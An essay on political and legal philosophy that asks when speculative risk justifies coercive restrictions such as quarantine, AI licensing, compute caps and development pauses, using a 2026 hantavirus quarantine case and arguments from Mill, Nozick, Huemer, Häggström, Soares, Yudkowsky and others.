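# When speculative risk justifies coercion: the clarity and net benefit requirements, applied to AI pauses, licensing and compute caps

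## What are coercive preventive restrictions, and what test must they pass?

A coercive preventive restriction is a rule that limits what people may do before they have harmed anyone, to make a future harm less likely. A state enforces it by force or the threat of a penalty. Examples include speed limits, quarantine orders and the requirement that drug companies get approval before selling a new medicine. In most such cases the harm is familiar, and officials can look up how often it happens.

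Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed restrictions of this kind on the development of artificial intelligence. The worst outcome they want to prevent is people losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves. This has never happened, and nobody has a trusted way to calculate how likely it is. One test of whether a state may use force against such a hazard has two parts. It must be reasonably clear that the restriction lowers the risk, and the reduction must outweigh the risks that the coercion creates.

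### Coercion, prevention and risk

Coercion here means a state or group of states making people comply by force or the threat of a penalty. Black's Law Dictionary, quoted in Wright's *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law* (2022), gives a similar definition, to "compel by force or threat". Philosophers and lawyers dispute the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, older writers took direct force as a plain case of it, while Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay shaped the modern debate, counted only threats that succeed. Other philosophers hold that a threat coerces only if carrying it out would violate someone's rights. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, tests that view on a habitual drink-driver who stops because a fair law threatens a penalty. Nobody has a right to drink and drive unpunished, so on the rights-based view the law does not coerce this driver,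 yet many people feel that it does. Wright thinks lawyers should drop the concept altogether. An advantage of the plain definition is that calling a restriction coercive implies that it needs a justification without implying that it is wrong.

Unlike punishment, which responds to something a person has done, a preventive restriction binds people who have done nothing wrong and may never do so. States often impose such restrictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal theorist Hans Kelsen counted the detention of suspects and the destruction of property among the law's coercive acts. Scholars have written far less about the limits of such measures than about the limits of punishment, a gap that the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Preventive Justice Project* set out to fill. In practice, states usually enforce preventive rules with punishment. A company that breaks a limit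 on AI training may have to pay a fine, but the fine is for breaking the limit rather than for causing injury, so it is only as defensible as the limit itself.

Economists often reserve "risk" for cases with known probabilities, such as a roulette wheel or an insurer's thousands of house fires, and use "uncertainty" where nobody knows the probabilities. Most writing on AI policy uses "risk" for both. Here, a speculative risk is a hazard with no record of past cases and no trusted model for calculating its probability. It may still be likely, but any number put on it relies on judgement. The governance essay *Radical Optionality* points out that experts disagree about which risks AI will pose and also about which measures would be appropriate. These are separate problems, and the test treats them separately.

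### Licensing, compute caps and pauses

Licensing makes it illegal to develop or release certain AI systems without prior official approval. It restricts developers, chiefly the few companies that build the most capable models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends such a rule in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that if a company's work might endanger everyone alive, the law should forbid it to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares this to what regulators already require for nuclear power and commercial flight.

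A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. This is usually measured by the number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats as a key determinant of what a large model can do. Such a cap reaches well beyond AI companies. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a threshold, restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, and track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models. Owners of ordinary computers would probably be unaffected too, though *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) presents this only as a hope, which would fail if dangerous AI came to need very little computing power.

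A pause is a halt to some or all advanced AI development, either for a set time or until developers meet a standard for resuming, called an exit condition. Not every pause is coercive. The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The letter set no penalty for ignoring it, and *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that no pause happened. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four schemes under which developers would stop when a model fails a safety evaluation. Three rely on public pressure or agreements among developers, and only the fourth legally requires developers to run the evaluations and to pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing that governments halt work towards AI far more capable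 than people, possibly for decades. It says that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

These categories overlap. A compute cap below the size of the next generation of training runs is a pause for the companies that planned those runs.

### The clarity requirement and the net benefit requirement

The test has two requirements. The clarity requirement is that it must be reasonably clear that the restriction lowers the risk. The net benefit requirement is that the reduction must outweigh the risks that the coercion creates. The test draws on several traditions in ethics and law. The most similar published framework is probably one for public health by James Childress and colleagues, which Allen and Selgelid (2017) examine in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*. Childress and colleagues require "effectiveness",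 meaning that officials must show that an infringement will probably protect public health, and "proportionality", meaning that the probable benefits must outweigh what the policy infringes. They also set three other conditions, including that officials minimise the infringement and explain it to the public.

The clarity requirement applies to the reduction in risk, not to the hazard itself. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if the state does nothing, and *r* the share of that probability that the restriction removes. The reduction in risk is then *p* × *r*. Someone can know a great deal about *p* and almost nothing about *r*. For example, street crime is clearly a hazard, but that does not mean a particular curfew would reduce it.

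Sometimes *r* is known and *p* is not. If a government bans a dangerous experiment and everyone obeys, the ban removes the whole chance of an accident in that experiment, so *r* is 1 whether that chance was one in ten or one in a billion. Real cases are messier. In *The Ethics of Quarantine*, Upshur (2003) recalls the start of the SARS outbreak in Toronto, when doctors did not know what organism caused the disease, how it spread or how long symptoms took to appear, but could see that it was spreading quickly to health care workers. Upshur judges that quarantine was likely justified in those weeks, provided that officials kept revising the rules as they learned more.

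So a speculative hazard does not automatically fail the clarity requirement. The net benefit requirement is harder to meet, because it needs at least a rough estimate of *p* × *r*, which is unknown when *p* is unknown. The value of *r* can also be negative, because a ban may push an activity towards people who take less care. Clarity therefore requires, at a minimum, confidence that the restriction lowers the risk rather than raising it. Courts and health authorities have their own standards for how much confidence is enough.

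### A quarantined traveller

In May 2026, American officials took passengers from the cruise ship MV Hondius to a quarantine unit in Omaha, Nebraska. According to ABC News' *Quarantine comes to an end* (2026), the ship had had an outbreak of the Andes virus, a hantavirus that may in rare cases spread between people, with 13 known cases and three deaths. Symptoms had taken up to 42 days to appear in past outbreaks, so officials set a 42-day monitoring period. One passenger, Angela Perryman, wanted to spend it at home in Florida, but the government ordered her to stay. The order is a clear example of preventive coercion because she had no symptoms and had broken no rule.

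The first example is simplified, with invented numbers and a virus that spreads more readily. A traveller has a one in 20 chance of having caught it. If she has and is not quarantined, she will infect two other people on average. A quarantine order prevents 90% of those infections, so it averts 0.05 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.09 infections in expectation, or about one for every 11 such travellers quarantined.

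The quarantine order easily meets the clarity requirement, because the virus spreads from person to person and someone alone in a room meets hardly anyone. For the net benefit requirement, officials must weigh the 0.09 infections against the dangers of the quarantine, such as the strain on the woman's mental health and the exposure of the staff who look after her. If the disease is often fatal and the unit is well run, the order meets this requirement too.

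If the disease is anthrax instead, quarantining her protects nobody else, because anthrax does not spread from person to person. So *r* is zero, and the order fails the clarity requirement even if anthrax is deadlier than the virus and she is just as likely to have it. She may need treatment, but Upshur concludes that quarantine for anthrax cannot be justified.

In a variation of the virus example, two other passengers, equally exposed, had planned to quarantine voluntarily and would have done so just as effectively, but news of the compulsory order frightens them into hiding. The order still averts 0.09 infections from the first traveller, just as clearly as before, but it fails the net benefit requirement because it adds 0.18 from the two who hid. The lost cooperation is a countervailing risk, a new or increased risk that the restriction itself causes. It counts against the restriction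 even though the harm is the same disease.

In NPR's *White House response to hantavirus and Ebola contrasts with COVID criticisms* (2026), Lawrence Gostin, a public health lawyer at Georgetown University, and others warn that harsh measures could drive exposed people into hiding. This is a prediction, but figures from Toronto suggest how much voluntary cooperation such measures could put at risk. Upshur reports that about 30,000 people there went into quarantine during the SARS outbreak, while the city's health department reported only 22 orders for mandatory detention. If a tougher policy had scared off 1% of the volunteers, the city would have lost about 300 people from quarantine, far more than it held by order.

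Perryman's own case depended instead on the available alternative to quarantine. Swenson and Stobbe (2026), in *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine*, report that federal officials would let passengers go home only with daily in-person checks and round-the-clock surveillance, which Florida refused to provide, offering a daily telehealth check instead. Michael Bell of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who oversaw the medical review, found this "adequate to protect public health", as News 5 Cleveland reported. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. overruled him, and the department maintained that she had to stay in quarantine to protect herself and her community.

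Nebraska therefore had to be compared with a monitored home, not with complete freedom. In the invented numbers, if home quarantine prevents 85% of infections and the unit prevents 90%, the unit prevents 0.005 more infections than home quarantine, not the 0.09 it prevents compared with no quarantine. In May, in NHPR's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine* (2026), Gostin called the evidence for the government "very strong" and said that Perryman needed to be separated from the population for a time. By mid-June, with Perryman still free of symptoms after five weeks, he called the decision to keep her in Nebraska "an egregious violation" of her rights. This looks like a change of mind, but the two views are compatible because home quarantine separates people too. None of the last eight passengers in the unit was reported to have fallen ill,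 but officials had to decide without knowing that, so it cannot settle whether the order was right.

### Risk against risk, or all the costs

The discussion so far has given little weight to the traveller's lost freedom. On a narrow reading of the net benefit requirement, the expected harm that the restriction prevents must exceed the expected harm from the countervailing risks. Perryman told Swenson and Stobbe that she longed to go outdoors and stand barefoot on a lawn, and the narrow reading gives that wish no weight. The wide reading counts every downside, including lost liberty and the benefits people forgo. The proportionality condition of Childress and colleagues is wide in this sense, since it balances all of a policy's good features against all of its bad ones.

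The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose the traveller's chance of infection is only one in 10,000, the quarantine unit is perfectly safe and nobody goes into hiding. The order then averts 0.00018 infections on average and causes none, so it passes the narrow version. To pass the wide version, officials would have to justify confining about 5,600 people for six weeks each to prevent one infection, and for most diseases they could not. The wide version is harder to apply, however, because somebody has to weigh six weeks of liberty against a fraction of an infection, and reasonable people will disagree.

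Disputes about AI often depend on this choice. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI and cede ground to authoritarian regimes. Both versions count these countervailing risks. Carlsmith also acknowledges that restraint delays the benefits of safe superintelligence for people alive today, but only the wide version counts that delay. Someone who weighs only risks may therefore approve a long pause that someone who also weighs delayed benefits would reject, even if they agree about every probability.

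The boundary is not perfectly firm. If a pause delays a medicine and a patient dies waiting, one side can call the death a forgone benefit and the other an increased risk of dying. Whether the death counts under the narrow version depends on which description is used. Lost liberty is harder to redescribe as a risk. A researcher who may not run an experiment, like a traveller who may not go home, has lost something even if nobody's safety suffers, and that loss counts only under the wide version.

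## Why may people be coerced because of a risk rather than a harm?

Officials kept Angela Perryman in Nebraska because she might infect someone. Like her, most people who create a risk harm no one. A driver who races through a village at night nearly always gets home without hitting anyone. A state that forbids such driving restricts many people who would have done no harm, so it needs a reason that does not depend on harm having occurred.

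### Mill's harm principle and Feinberg's rule

The usual starting point is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He required that the conduct being prevented be "calculated to produce evil to someone else" (quoted in Ribeiro 2017, *The Harm Principle*). Victorians often used "calculated to" to mean "likely to", so Mill was probably not thinking only of harm that had already happened. Elsewhere he allows society to step in where there is "a definite risk of damage".

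Mill did not say how likely or how serious the damage must be. Almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk, and if every risk counted, the principle would protect hardly any liberty. The word "definite" helps us judge the speeding driver, but not a hazard whose probability nobody can calculate.

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to fill this gap in *Harm to Others* (1984). According to *Harm Principles*, Feinberg starts from a presumption in favour of liberty, which lawmakers can rebut only with certain kinds of reason, and preventing harm to others is always one of them. Where the harm is only possible, he weighs how bad it would be, how likely it is, and how valuable the conduct is to the person doing it and to everyone else. The worse the harm, the less likely it has to be before the state may forbid the conduct. People should also tolerate more risk from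 more valuable conduct. An ambulance crew may therefore drive faster than the law allows a joyrider to drive, even if both are equally likely to hit a pedestrian.

This works well when officials know roughly how often ambulances hit people, but much less well for extinction. Suppose that, for an activity of a given value, a one in 10,000 chance of killing one person is just enough to justify a ban. If all that matters is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, a one in 80 trillion chance of killing all eight billion people is also enough. Anyone who could describe a way for an activity to end the world could then get it banned.

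In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström does a similar calculation for the release of a new AI model. A one in a million chance that it kills everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but will not condemn a release because of it alone, since decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Feinberg could also avoid condemning the release, because his rule gives only the direction in which each factor counts and not a formula, but this means the rule does not settle the hardest cases.

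Feinberg's three factors also describe the conduct and not the ban, so a restriction that satisfies his rule may still fail the clarity requirement.

### Why not allow the risk and make people pay for the damage?

Robert Nozick is useful here because he gave the state so little power. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends only a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Nozick pictures a boundary around each person and asks why crossing it without consent should be forbidden, rather than allowed as long as the person who crosses pays the victim full compensation. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened. Nozick uses "forbid" to mean adding a penalty on top of the compensation.

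One reason to forbid an act, rather than only require compensation, is that some offenders will not get caught. Suppose an act brings a gain of $1,000, and an offender who is caught must pay $2,000 in compensation and other costs. If the authorities catch one offender in five, the expected gain is 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 and the expected cost is 0.2 × $2,000 = $400. The expected gain exceeds the expected cost, so compensation alone does not deter the act.

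Nozick's next reason is that a rule of trespassing first and compensating afterwards divides the benefit unfairly. If a landowner would accept $100 to let someone cross a field, and the other person would pay up to $500, they would normally agree on a price in between. Under this rule, the landowner gets only $100 and the trespasser keeps the remaining $400 of benefit.

Nozick finds the argument from fear more interesting. If someone told you, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised you $2,000 if it happened, you would spend the month afraid, even if you might think a neighbour lucky to have received that sum for a broken arm. (Nozick doubts that people would feel the same about a warning that someone might take their car and compensate them for it.) If the law allowed assault as long as the attacker compensated the victim, many people would live in fear without ever being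 attacked. No particular attacker would have caused their fear, so nobody would compensate them for it. He therefore thinks the public as a whole, not only the victims, has an interest in forbidding assault.

However, fear is an awkward basis for regulating technology because it depends on what people believe. It gives a reason to ban a harmless machine that frightens people, but no reason to ban a deadly one that nobody has heard of. Nozick himself wonders whether people who grew up among random attacks would learn to put up with them. If they would, he says, fear is not a very deep explanation of why the law forbids such acts.

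Another difficulty, which Nozick discusses at length, is that risky acts can each be too safe to worry anyone but dangerous together. Forbidding all of them would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to choose which may continue. A society might decide that trains and mines are worth the risk to passers-by, but that playing Russian roulette on passers-by is not, even at the same odds. Making that choice takes a central body with authority that individuals acting separately do not have.

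AI releases have the same structure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a chance of extinction of up to 2% for AI's benefits. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If every new model from every company carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49%, even though no company had exceeded the limit. A licensing authority could track the total risk, though it would still have to estimate the risk of each release.

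Drawing the line by individual rights instead is difficult. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers believe in a right not to be put at risk, but that attempts to spell it out run into "notorious puzzles". Nozick describes one. Suppose an act violates someone's rights whenever its expected harm to that person exceeds some fixed amount. In the tradition he works in, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed amount can be no more than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, or a billion pennies, then a one in a billion chance of killing someone is already at the limit. A great deal of ordinary driving would therefore violate somebody's rights. Nozick found no better line and admitted that no satisfactory theory existed.

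### What does the state owe to the people it restricts?

Many people who take risks could not pay for the damage if things went wrong. Forbidding all uninsured risks would leave little freedom, but allowing them all would make some people bear the damage from other people's choices. Nozick gives the example of a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nobody can tell in advance which drivers with epilepsy will be harmless, and Nozick asks why the harmless ones should bear the whole burden of other people's ignorance.

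He says others may forbid the driving but must make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. He calls this the principle of compensation. It does not cover everyone who loses something. Someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people gets nothing, and neither does a manufacturer who may not use its most profitable process because it is dangerous but has other profitable ones. Compensation depends on whether the prohibition leaves someone badly off compared with the normal situation, as losing the only way to earn a living might.

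A large AI company with other products would therefore have a weak claim after a ban on its riskiest training runs. A specialist would have a stronger claim if the ban made their only employable skill useless. Patients who lose a treatment that AI would have discovered have no claim, because nobody has forbidden them to do anything.

The principle also works as a rough test of net benefit. Nozick argues that if the restricted people lose more than everyone else gains in security, the others will be unable or unwilling to pay enough compensation, and the prohibition will not go ahead. The test counts lost liberty only where it amounts to a disadvantage, so it is narrower than the wide version of the net benefit requirement. It also assumes that the people who gain can pay, but future generations, who have a large stake in avoiding extinction, cannot contribute.

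Nozick argues that the state may have a right to forbid an activity only if it compensates those it disadvantages. This is his reply to the objection that the state either has a right to forbid the activity, and owes nothing, or has no such right, and should not forbid it. The reply is coherent, but the principle remains vague about who counts as disadvantaged, and he writes that he is not "completely comfortable" using it with its details unfinished. He needed it to argue that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that this larger attempt fails at every step. The principle of compensation could still be right, because the claims of the driver with epilepsy do not depend on how states began.

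In chapter 6 Nozick discusses preventive restraint, which includes curfews and the detention of people expected to do harm. He thinks restraint may be legitimate if the process leading to the harm is already under way and requires no further wrongful decision, provided that the public pays compensation. If the harm depends on a decision to do wrong that the person has not yet made, he thinks locking them up for it is impermissible. Even where detention may be legitimate, compensation would be expensive. He suggests that only a fenced area with resort hotels and recreational facilities might compensate people for losing their place in society. He does not propose building one, but uses the example to show supporters of detention what they would have to pay for, and he concludes that there is "little, if any, scope" for detention.

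Quarantine belongs to the first kind, since a virus can spread without anyone deciding to do wrong. On Nozick's view, the government could confine Perryman if the danger was great enough, but it would have owed her comfortable conditions for the six weeks. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system is similar, because disaster could follow even if everyone at the company meant well. A ban on publishing a model because criminals might misuse it is harder to defend this way, since the harm depends on choices the criminals have yet to make. The distinction may not matter much, though. Nozick points out that laws against private revenge are preventive too, and says he does not know whether they differ, as a matter of justice, from other preventive restraints.

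### Huemer's lifeboat

Michael Huemer, another libertarian philosopher, uses fewer assumptions. In a 2012 Econlib preview of Huemer's book on political authority, the economist Bryan Caplan describes its starting point as the ordinary belief that people should not coerce others without a good reason. A good reason might be that something very bad will happen otherwise. Huemer then applies the same standard to governments, so an official needs as good a reason to threaten someone as a private person would.

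Huemer's best case for coercion is a lifeboat that is taking on water and will sink unless the passengers bail. Most of them refuse, but one has a gun. Huemer thinks this passenger may force the others to bail. But having the gun does not entitle the passenger to make them hand over money for an unrelated good cause, because the emergency justifies only what it takes to keep the boat afloat. By the same reasoning, the right to stop a dangerous training run does not give a state the right to use its new powers to protect domestic companies from competition.

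The lifeboat passes both parts of the test. The water is visible, everyone knows that bailing removes it, and being threatened is much better than drowning. Suppose instead that the boat is dry, and the passenger with the gun has a theory that the hull will fail during the night, which half the others reject. Drowning would be just as bad, but the reason for using force is weaker. AI is closer to this second case, because people disagree about whether the evidence offered so far shows a real danger.

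One reader of the Econlib post, signing as Finch, objected that Huemer's standard is much stricter than most people's. Most people accept taxes that feed poor children, and send their own children to bed, without believing that a catastrophe would otherwise follow. Huemer replied that people do not accept coercion between private adults just because it has a slight net benefit. They apply a lower standard to governments because they believe governments have special authority, and he thinks no argument for this belief succeeds. Another reader imagined a private group with trained lawyers, fair courts and decent prisons that summoned its neighbours to jury service. The neighbours would be outraged, even if the group's justice system was as good as the state's.

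That example shows that people treat states differently, but not that they are wrong to. Someone could equally conclude that states have authority and that philosophers have yet to explain it well. The disagreement affects how far a restriction's benefits should have to exceed its drawbacks to meet the net benefit requirement. Huemer's view rules out a restriction whose benefits barely exceed its drawbacks, while Finch would accept it if it worked. Both would probably accept a restriction that clearly prevented a substantial chance of everyone dying.

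### When nobody would be left to pay

Compensation after the event is impossible if humanity goes extinct, because no one would be left to pay or receive it. Nozick notes that if no one can pay compensation for an injury, a rule that allows the act only on condition of payment in effect forbids it. That seems too strict if the rule covers every act with even a tiny chance of contributing to extinction. His remaining option is to charge people in advance for imposing the risk, and to pay everyone exposed to it.

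Handfield and Pisciotta defend a similar idea about ordinary accidents, David McCarthy's suggestion that the law should be understood as holding people liable for imposing a risk on others. A reckless driver would then owe something even if nobody was in the road.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about AI, applies the idea to AI companies and calls it "apocalypse insurance". He is addressing libertarians who might think that restricting AI conflicts with their principles. Libertarians already accept that a factory owner should pay for the lead dust that lands on a neighbour's child. If the owner might do more damage than he can pay for, he should carry insurance, because otherwise he keeps the profits while others bear the losses, which Soares considers a form of theft. Normal liability insurance would not help against extinction,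 because the insurer would never have to pay a claim and could sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants an AI company to pay every person at risk now, in proportion to the danger, and to stop if it cannot afford to.

The compensation a company would owe for imposing a risk depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose people would accept, on average, $10,000 in exchange for a 1% chance of death. A company that exposed eight billion people to that chance would owe $80 trillion, which no company could pay. If the chance were one in a million and the price fell in proportion, each person would receive $1 and the total would be roughly $8 billion, which a large AI company could probably raise. Expert estimates of AI risk differ by at least this factor of 10,000, so even if the principle is sound, nobody knows how much to charge for a speculative risk.

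Soares also counts the risks that companies impose on strangers but not the benefits that strangers receive free, such as cheaper medicines. If companies must pay for the risks, they could fairly ask to deduct those benefits. The deduction might greatly reduce what they owe if the risk is small, but it would make little difference if the risk is as large as Soares thinks. The people who valued the benefits least would still have a complaint.

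He does not expect anyone to set the scheme up. He would prefer a system that excluded reckless companies from trade without using force. No such system exists, so he supports an internationally coordinated shutdown of AI development, enforced by states. Under the insurance argument, someone can distrust governments and still think a restriction justified, as long as the risk is large and the people who create it cannot cover it.

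### Can people consent to a risk that everyone shares?

Some people would not accept a 1% chance of death for $10,000 or any other sum. Häggström illustrates their complaint with a taxi driver who reaches a lifting bridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström was writing in August 2025. The model's potential benefits were far greater than five minutes saved and the possible loss was incomparably worse, but nobody could calculate its probability. The driver also asked the passengers first, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives were at stake.

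GPT-5 did not cause a catastrophe, but people can reasonably object to a risk imposed on them against their will even if no harm follows. Passengers taken on a bridge jump they had refused, for example, would have a grievance even if they survived.

In such cases, medicine strictly requires each patient's informed consent. Häggström doubts that this rule can work for technologies that affect everyone. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out that no large project can ever go ahead if every affected person has a veto. Without a veto, some people face a risk they haven't agreed to, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. A veto would also have blocked much of the technological progress that made people richer.

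The same problem arises on a smaller scale in everyday life. Pilots fly over houses whose occupants never agreed to it, and drivers endanger pedestrians who do not own cars. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. If imposing any risk without consent were wrong, everyday activities like these would be wrong too.

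In a proposal that Nozick discusses, the legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let others impose normal risks on them in exchange for the freedom to impose such risks themselves. For example, a cyclist accepts some danger from cars and in return may pose a small danger to pedestrians. Nozick thinks this is less fair than compensating people for each risk, but far cheaper to run. It is unfair to some people, such as a child who dies in an accident before having had the chance to impose any risks on others.

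Fried's exchange justifies the risks imposed by frontier AI developers much less well than those imposed by motorists. A farmer in Kenya cannot train a dangerous model, so the farmer gets no matching freedom in return for accepting the risk from one. The developers could reply that the farmer may benefit from AI in other ways, as a village benefits from a railway that only one company runs. This reply is fair when the risks are small, but weaker when the farmer faces a risk of death that they had no part in choosing, and weaker still if most of the benefits go to people elsewhere.

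Häggström's solution is collective consent through democratic elections. AI risk would have to be a central campaign issue, and voters would have to understand it. He wrote that neither condition was met. A legislature's failure to forbid a company's work is poor evidence of what informed voters would accept, though the company might argue that elected governments have had years to forbid it and have chosen not to.

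Elections only partly solve the problem, because voters in one country cannot consent for people in another, and an outvoted minority still faces a risk it opposed. Restrictions raise the same difficulty, since a pause would make patients wait for medicines without each patient's consent. Both the companies and the states that might stop them would be deciding for people who disagree. Defenders of public justification would require each state to have reasons for its coercion that those people could reasonably accept.

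### Who may use the force?

If the state needs the same kind of reason to coerce people as a private person does, a reason that justifies a law might also seem to justify private violence. Critics of the movement against superintelligence have argued that people who believe AI will kill everyone ought, by their own logic, to attack AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejects this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house.

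Yudkowsky admits that law rests on force. Someone who refuses to pay taxes, then refuses to pay the fine, and then refuses to go to jail will eventually face armed officers. But in a well-run state this force is predictable and avoidable, because the rules come from a short list of authorities and citizens can stay safe by learning and obeying them. They cannot do this with private attackers, whose rules are unknown and whose number has no limit. Under the law Yudkowsky wants, Altman would be told not to build superintelligence and would have nothing else to fear. Yudkowsky accepts that an unjust law can be predictable too, so predictability is not enough to justify a law, but it does explain why people who would hate a ban still find it less frightening than a firebomb.

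One commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that it always comes from the state. In the English Civil War, the commenter argued, Parliament fought Charles I in the name of legal norms that the king was breaking. States can also be capricious, for example when officials decide case by case whom to prosecute. This objection does little to justify throwing a petrol bomb, since the attacker follows no public rules at all, but it matters for licensing. If an AI regulator refused licences without published standards, its force would be nominally lawful but would lack the predictability that Yudkowsky values.

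His other argument is that violence would not reduce the risk. If a company's leader tried to shut it down, he writes, the company would replace that person. If one company closed, its rivals would buy its chips. If a researcher did not make a discovery, somebody else would make it a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would therefore slightly delay everyone's death from superintelligence, rather than save 5% of the people it would kill. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is.

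Private violence fails the clarity requirement because *r*, the share of the risk that it removes, is close to zero and could even be negative. Yudkowsky thinks that attacks reduce public sympathy for his movement and so make a treaty less likely. He cites statistics showing that non-violent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with working police forces. Some commenters disputed those statistics because successful revolutionaries often hide or excuse the violence they used. But their examples were mostly attempts to overthrow a government, and a new government in one country would not stop AI development in the others. Whatever the statistics show, an attack that delayed AI development by a few months would still be unpredictable and would still wrong its victims.

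The argument about effectiveness also counts against some laws that apply in only one country. When politicians asked Yudkowsky about their proposed national ban on new data centres, he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. The politicians later added a ban on exporting specialised chips to countries without similar rules. On his reasoning, a pause in one country would mostly move the work elsewhere, unless the delay itself was useful or other countries followed. He concludes that the law must apply everywhere and that the chips must be kept in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He also thinks states must be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike if diplomacy fails.

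## Why must the reduction in risk be clear, and how clear?

Yudkowsky thinks states should threaten air strikes over a hazard that some AI researchers consider negligible. Even if he is right about the hazard, people who disagree would have to obey the same law, and they can fairly ask why. The three main arguments for requiring the reduction in risk to be reasonably clear are that coercion needs reasons that the people coerced can accept, that its burdens are certain while its benefits are not, and that officials can easily abuse a low standard of proof.

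### Reasons that everyone can accept

Most liberals share Feinberg's presumption in favour of liberty, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. Mill wrote that "the a priori assumption is in favour of freedom", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996), and John Rawls made a similar presumption. The American philosopher Gerald Gaus probably defended the presumption at greatest length. In *The Range of Justice*, an essay on the limits of reasonable disagreement, he explains that classical liberals regard coercion as a dangerous tool and so want the benefits of a law to be "manifest and significant". This is close to the clarity requirement. But Gaus warns that classical liberals' own views about which laws work also depend on uncertain evidence.

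The presumption settles who has to give reasons but not what kind of reasons are sufficient. Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, holds that respecting people as free and equal means that coercive laws must be justified to all of them. This is the principle of public justification. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a coercive law is justified only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. On some views, the reasons can differ from person to person. A parent might accept a rule about chatbots to protect a child, and a bank might accept the same rule to prevent fraud.

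Most defenders of the principle ask what people would accept if they reasoned well and had decent information, so someone who objects out of stubbornness or confusion has no veto. This test works well for seat belts, because a doubter can look up the crash figures, but less well for a speculative risk such as advanced AI escaping human control, because nobody knows whether that will happen. Given what anyone can know today, some people would accept a pause and others would reject it, without either group making an obvious mistake.

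In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) apply the principle to AI. They argue that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Unlike a forecaster who gives odds on a horse race, a government that restricts people because of a forecast owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no existing estimate of extinction risk from AI comes with an adequate one.

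Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". Campaigners use high estimates of the risk to argue for restrictions, so they must justify those estimates and answer the worry that the estimates are inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to examine as carefully why the estimates might be too low, but they would if somebody used low estimates to argue for restricting people.

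### Would the principle abolish existing law?

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate "a massive swath" of current law and prevent most new regulation. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could estimate or guess at the risks but not calculate them. Tokson imagines a regulator whose scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm but cannot say precisely how likely this is. He thinks it would be absurd for the regulator to do nothing for that reason alone, though he accepts that it could have other reasons, such as judging that the innovation is worth more than the harm.

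Tokson is right about the principle as Narayanan and Kapoor word it, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many laws. He is less fair to their policy, because they support government measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Philosophers call Tokson's complaint the empty set objection. If any reasonable person's disagreement can defeat a law, hardly any laws are left. Gaus replies that people should compare each proposal with having no law at all, not with their own favourite. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister 2011) reproduces Gaus's example of four citizens and four proposed laws, A to D. All four citizens prefer A and B to no law. Two think C is worse than no law, and one thinks the same of D. That eliminates C and D, even though each was some citizen's favourite, and the citizens may choose between A and B by a reasonable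 procedure such as a vote.

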